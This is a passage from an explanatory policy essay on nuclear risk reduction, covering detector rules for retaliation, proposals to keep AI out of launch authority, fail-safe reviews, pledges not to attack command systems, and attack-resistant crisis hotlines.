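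A stricter rule prevents more mistaken launches but also blocks more genuine retaliation. In an invented example, a commander has three independent detectors. Each has a 70% chance of surviving and reporting a real attack, and a 1% chance of giving a false report when communications fail for a harmless reason.

| Detectors that must report an explosion | Real attacks in which the rule permits retaliation | Harmless silences in which the rule wrongly permits it |
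|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97% | 3% |
| At least two | 78% | 0.03% |
| All three | 34% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two detectors instead of one makes a wrongful permission to launch about a hundred times rarer, but it also prevents the commander from retaliating in about a fifth of the cases where one detector would have allowed it. This is worthwhile if deterrence does not need near-certain retaliation. Requiring all three detectors would let an enemy prevent most retaliation by breaking one of them. All these figures would be worse if the detectors shared a cable or a power supply.

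The main objection to publishing the rule is that an enemy would learn how many detectors to destroy to prevent retaliation, and a third party would learn how many to deceive to cause it. A government could publish the principle and keep the list of instruments secret, but other states could not then verify that the order existed. Verification matters less here than it would for an arms treaty, because the rule protects against mistakes by a state's own officers, and it does so even if foreigners doubt that it exists.

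Some supporters of disarmament worry instead that requiring human control could seem to permit the use of nuclear weapons. When Zimbabwe (2025) explained its vote for the UN resolution, it insisted that a demand for human control was not a licence to use them. Detailed rules on when an officer has enough evidence might look like such a licence.

### Keeping AI out of the trigger

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Kimball (2026) proposes "firebreaks" in command systems. He would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI from choosing targets, both in war plans and during a nuclear war.

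A physical gap between the AI and the launch system would stop software from sending a launch order, and so would prevent an AI-driven dead hand. But an isolated commander could still read the AI's assessment and launch because of it. To cover that case, the rule would also have to exclude the AI's conclusion from the conditions for launch.

Any such rule must define AI. Missile-warning computers have long applied fixed rules to sensor readings, and specialists at a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) counted some of this software as "classic AI". Banning all of it would leave a commander with little more than direct observation and radiation readings. A ban limited to machine learning would be clearer, but it would not cover badly designed fixed-rule programs, which can also misidentify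 sunlight as a missile.

Verifying a ban would be harder still, because inspectors can count silos, but a state could replace its warning software soon after they left. Participants in the same workshop feared that states would assume a rival had already connected its warning sensors to automatic launch. They also suggested that AI might eventually help forces operate where communications are denied, which is where a ban would most disadvantage a commander.

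One compromise is to let the commander's program report only faults, so that its assessment could delay a launch but never help justify one.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and the systems around them might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. A federal commission conducting such a review led the US Navy to lock up the Trident launch keys. As that case shows, the main attraction of these reviews is that a government can find and fix a weakness without negotiating with anyone or revealing its procedures.

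The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold new reviews that cover AI. It argues that earlier reviewers could assume systems would behave largely as designed and engineers could test them adequately, but that these assumptions may no longer hold. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a risk framework suggests two tests reviewers could include: attacking the AI with false data, and trying it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

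Reviewers could study the case of the isolated commander by running an exercise in which crews lose contact and the AI then raises a false alarm. Counting how many crews accept the alarm would produce evidence that nobody has published. The exercise would be artificial, because crews who expect a test may be more suspicious than crews in a war, but even a few simulated launches would be a reason to change the rules.

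The chief weakness of secret reviews is that they give other states little reassurance. A government can hide an embarrassing finding or ignore it. A software update can also make a review out of date, so a state would need to repeat at least part of it after each change. Kimball would add outside pressure by having nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI and their safeguards to a standing group of government experts. The resistance to the UN's much milder request suggests that few states would agree.

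### Pledges not to attack command systems

A pledge not to attack other countries' nuclear command systems would be meant to prevent leaders from being cut off in the first place. It could cover cyber-attacks on command networks as well as strikes on satellites, which the RSIS commentary says the major powers should renounce.

Such a pledge would make losses of contact rarer, but it would give an officer who did lose contact more reason for alarm. In the earlier invented example, a commander who lost contact faced a 13% chance of a nuclear attack, because a cyber-attack was the most likely cause. Suppose a pledge makes cyber-attacks on the links ten times rarer. Silences without a nuclear attack then fall from about six in a thousand hours to one and a half, and the chance that any remaining silence means a nuclear attack rises to 38%. The pledge would still help, because there would be far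 fewer occasions for a mistake.

States would struggle to verify compliance with the pledge, because an intruder who is only gathering intelligence may use the same access as one preparing to cut the links, and the victim may detect neither. Governments would also have to tell each other which systems were off limits, which would provide a list of targets if the pledge failed. Satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces would make the pledge even harder to keep in a war.

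In 1994, Russia and the United States promised not to aim missiles at each other. The promise cannot be verified, and it offers little protection in a war because crews can restore the targets within minutes. Russia still lists non-targeting among the measures it observes, however. An unverifiable pledge on command systems might similarly restrain peacetime planning without constraining anyone who had decided to strike.

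### Crisis links that survive an attack

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* counts crisis hotlines among the measures that can lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear war. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. A separate 1971 agreement requires each to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Without that notice, a government might mistake a fault or a third party's intrusion for the start of an attack.

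The original hotline linked Washington and Moscow, which would be among the first targets in a nuclear war. A link meant to survive an attack would need terminals at alternate command posts and on aircraft, with several independent routes between them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, has proposed a simple, hardened system of this kind, called CATALINK, that several nuclear powers could share.

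A better hotline between governments would help an isolated commander only indirectly. It might let surviving leaders agree to stop fighting, or establish that a single explosion was an accident, but those leaders would still have to reach their own submarines. The enemy could try to contact a submarine directly, but the captain would have no reason to believe a message from the enemy saying that his government had survived and wanted him to hold fire.

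Verification is fairly easy because each side can test the line every day. But the other side might not answer, or might not believe what it heard. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a nuclear crisis, an attacker might also use the line to deny an attack already under way.
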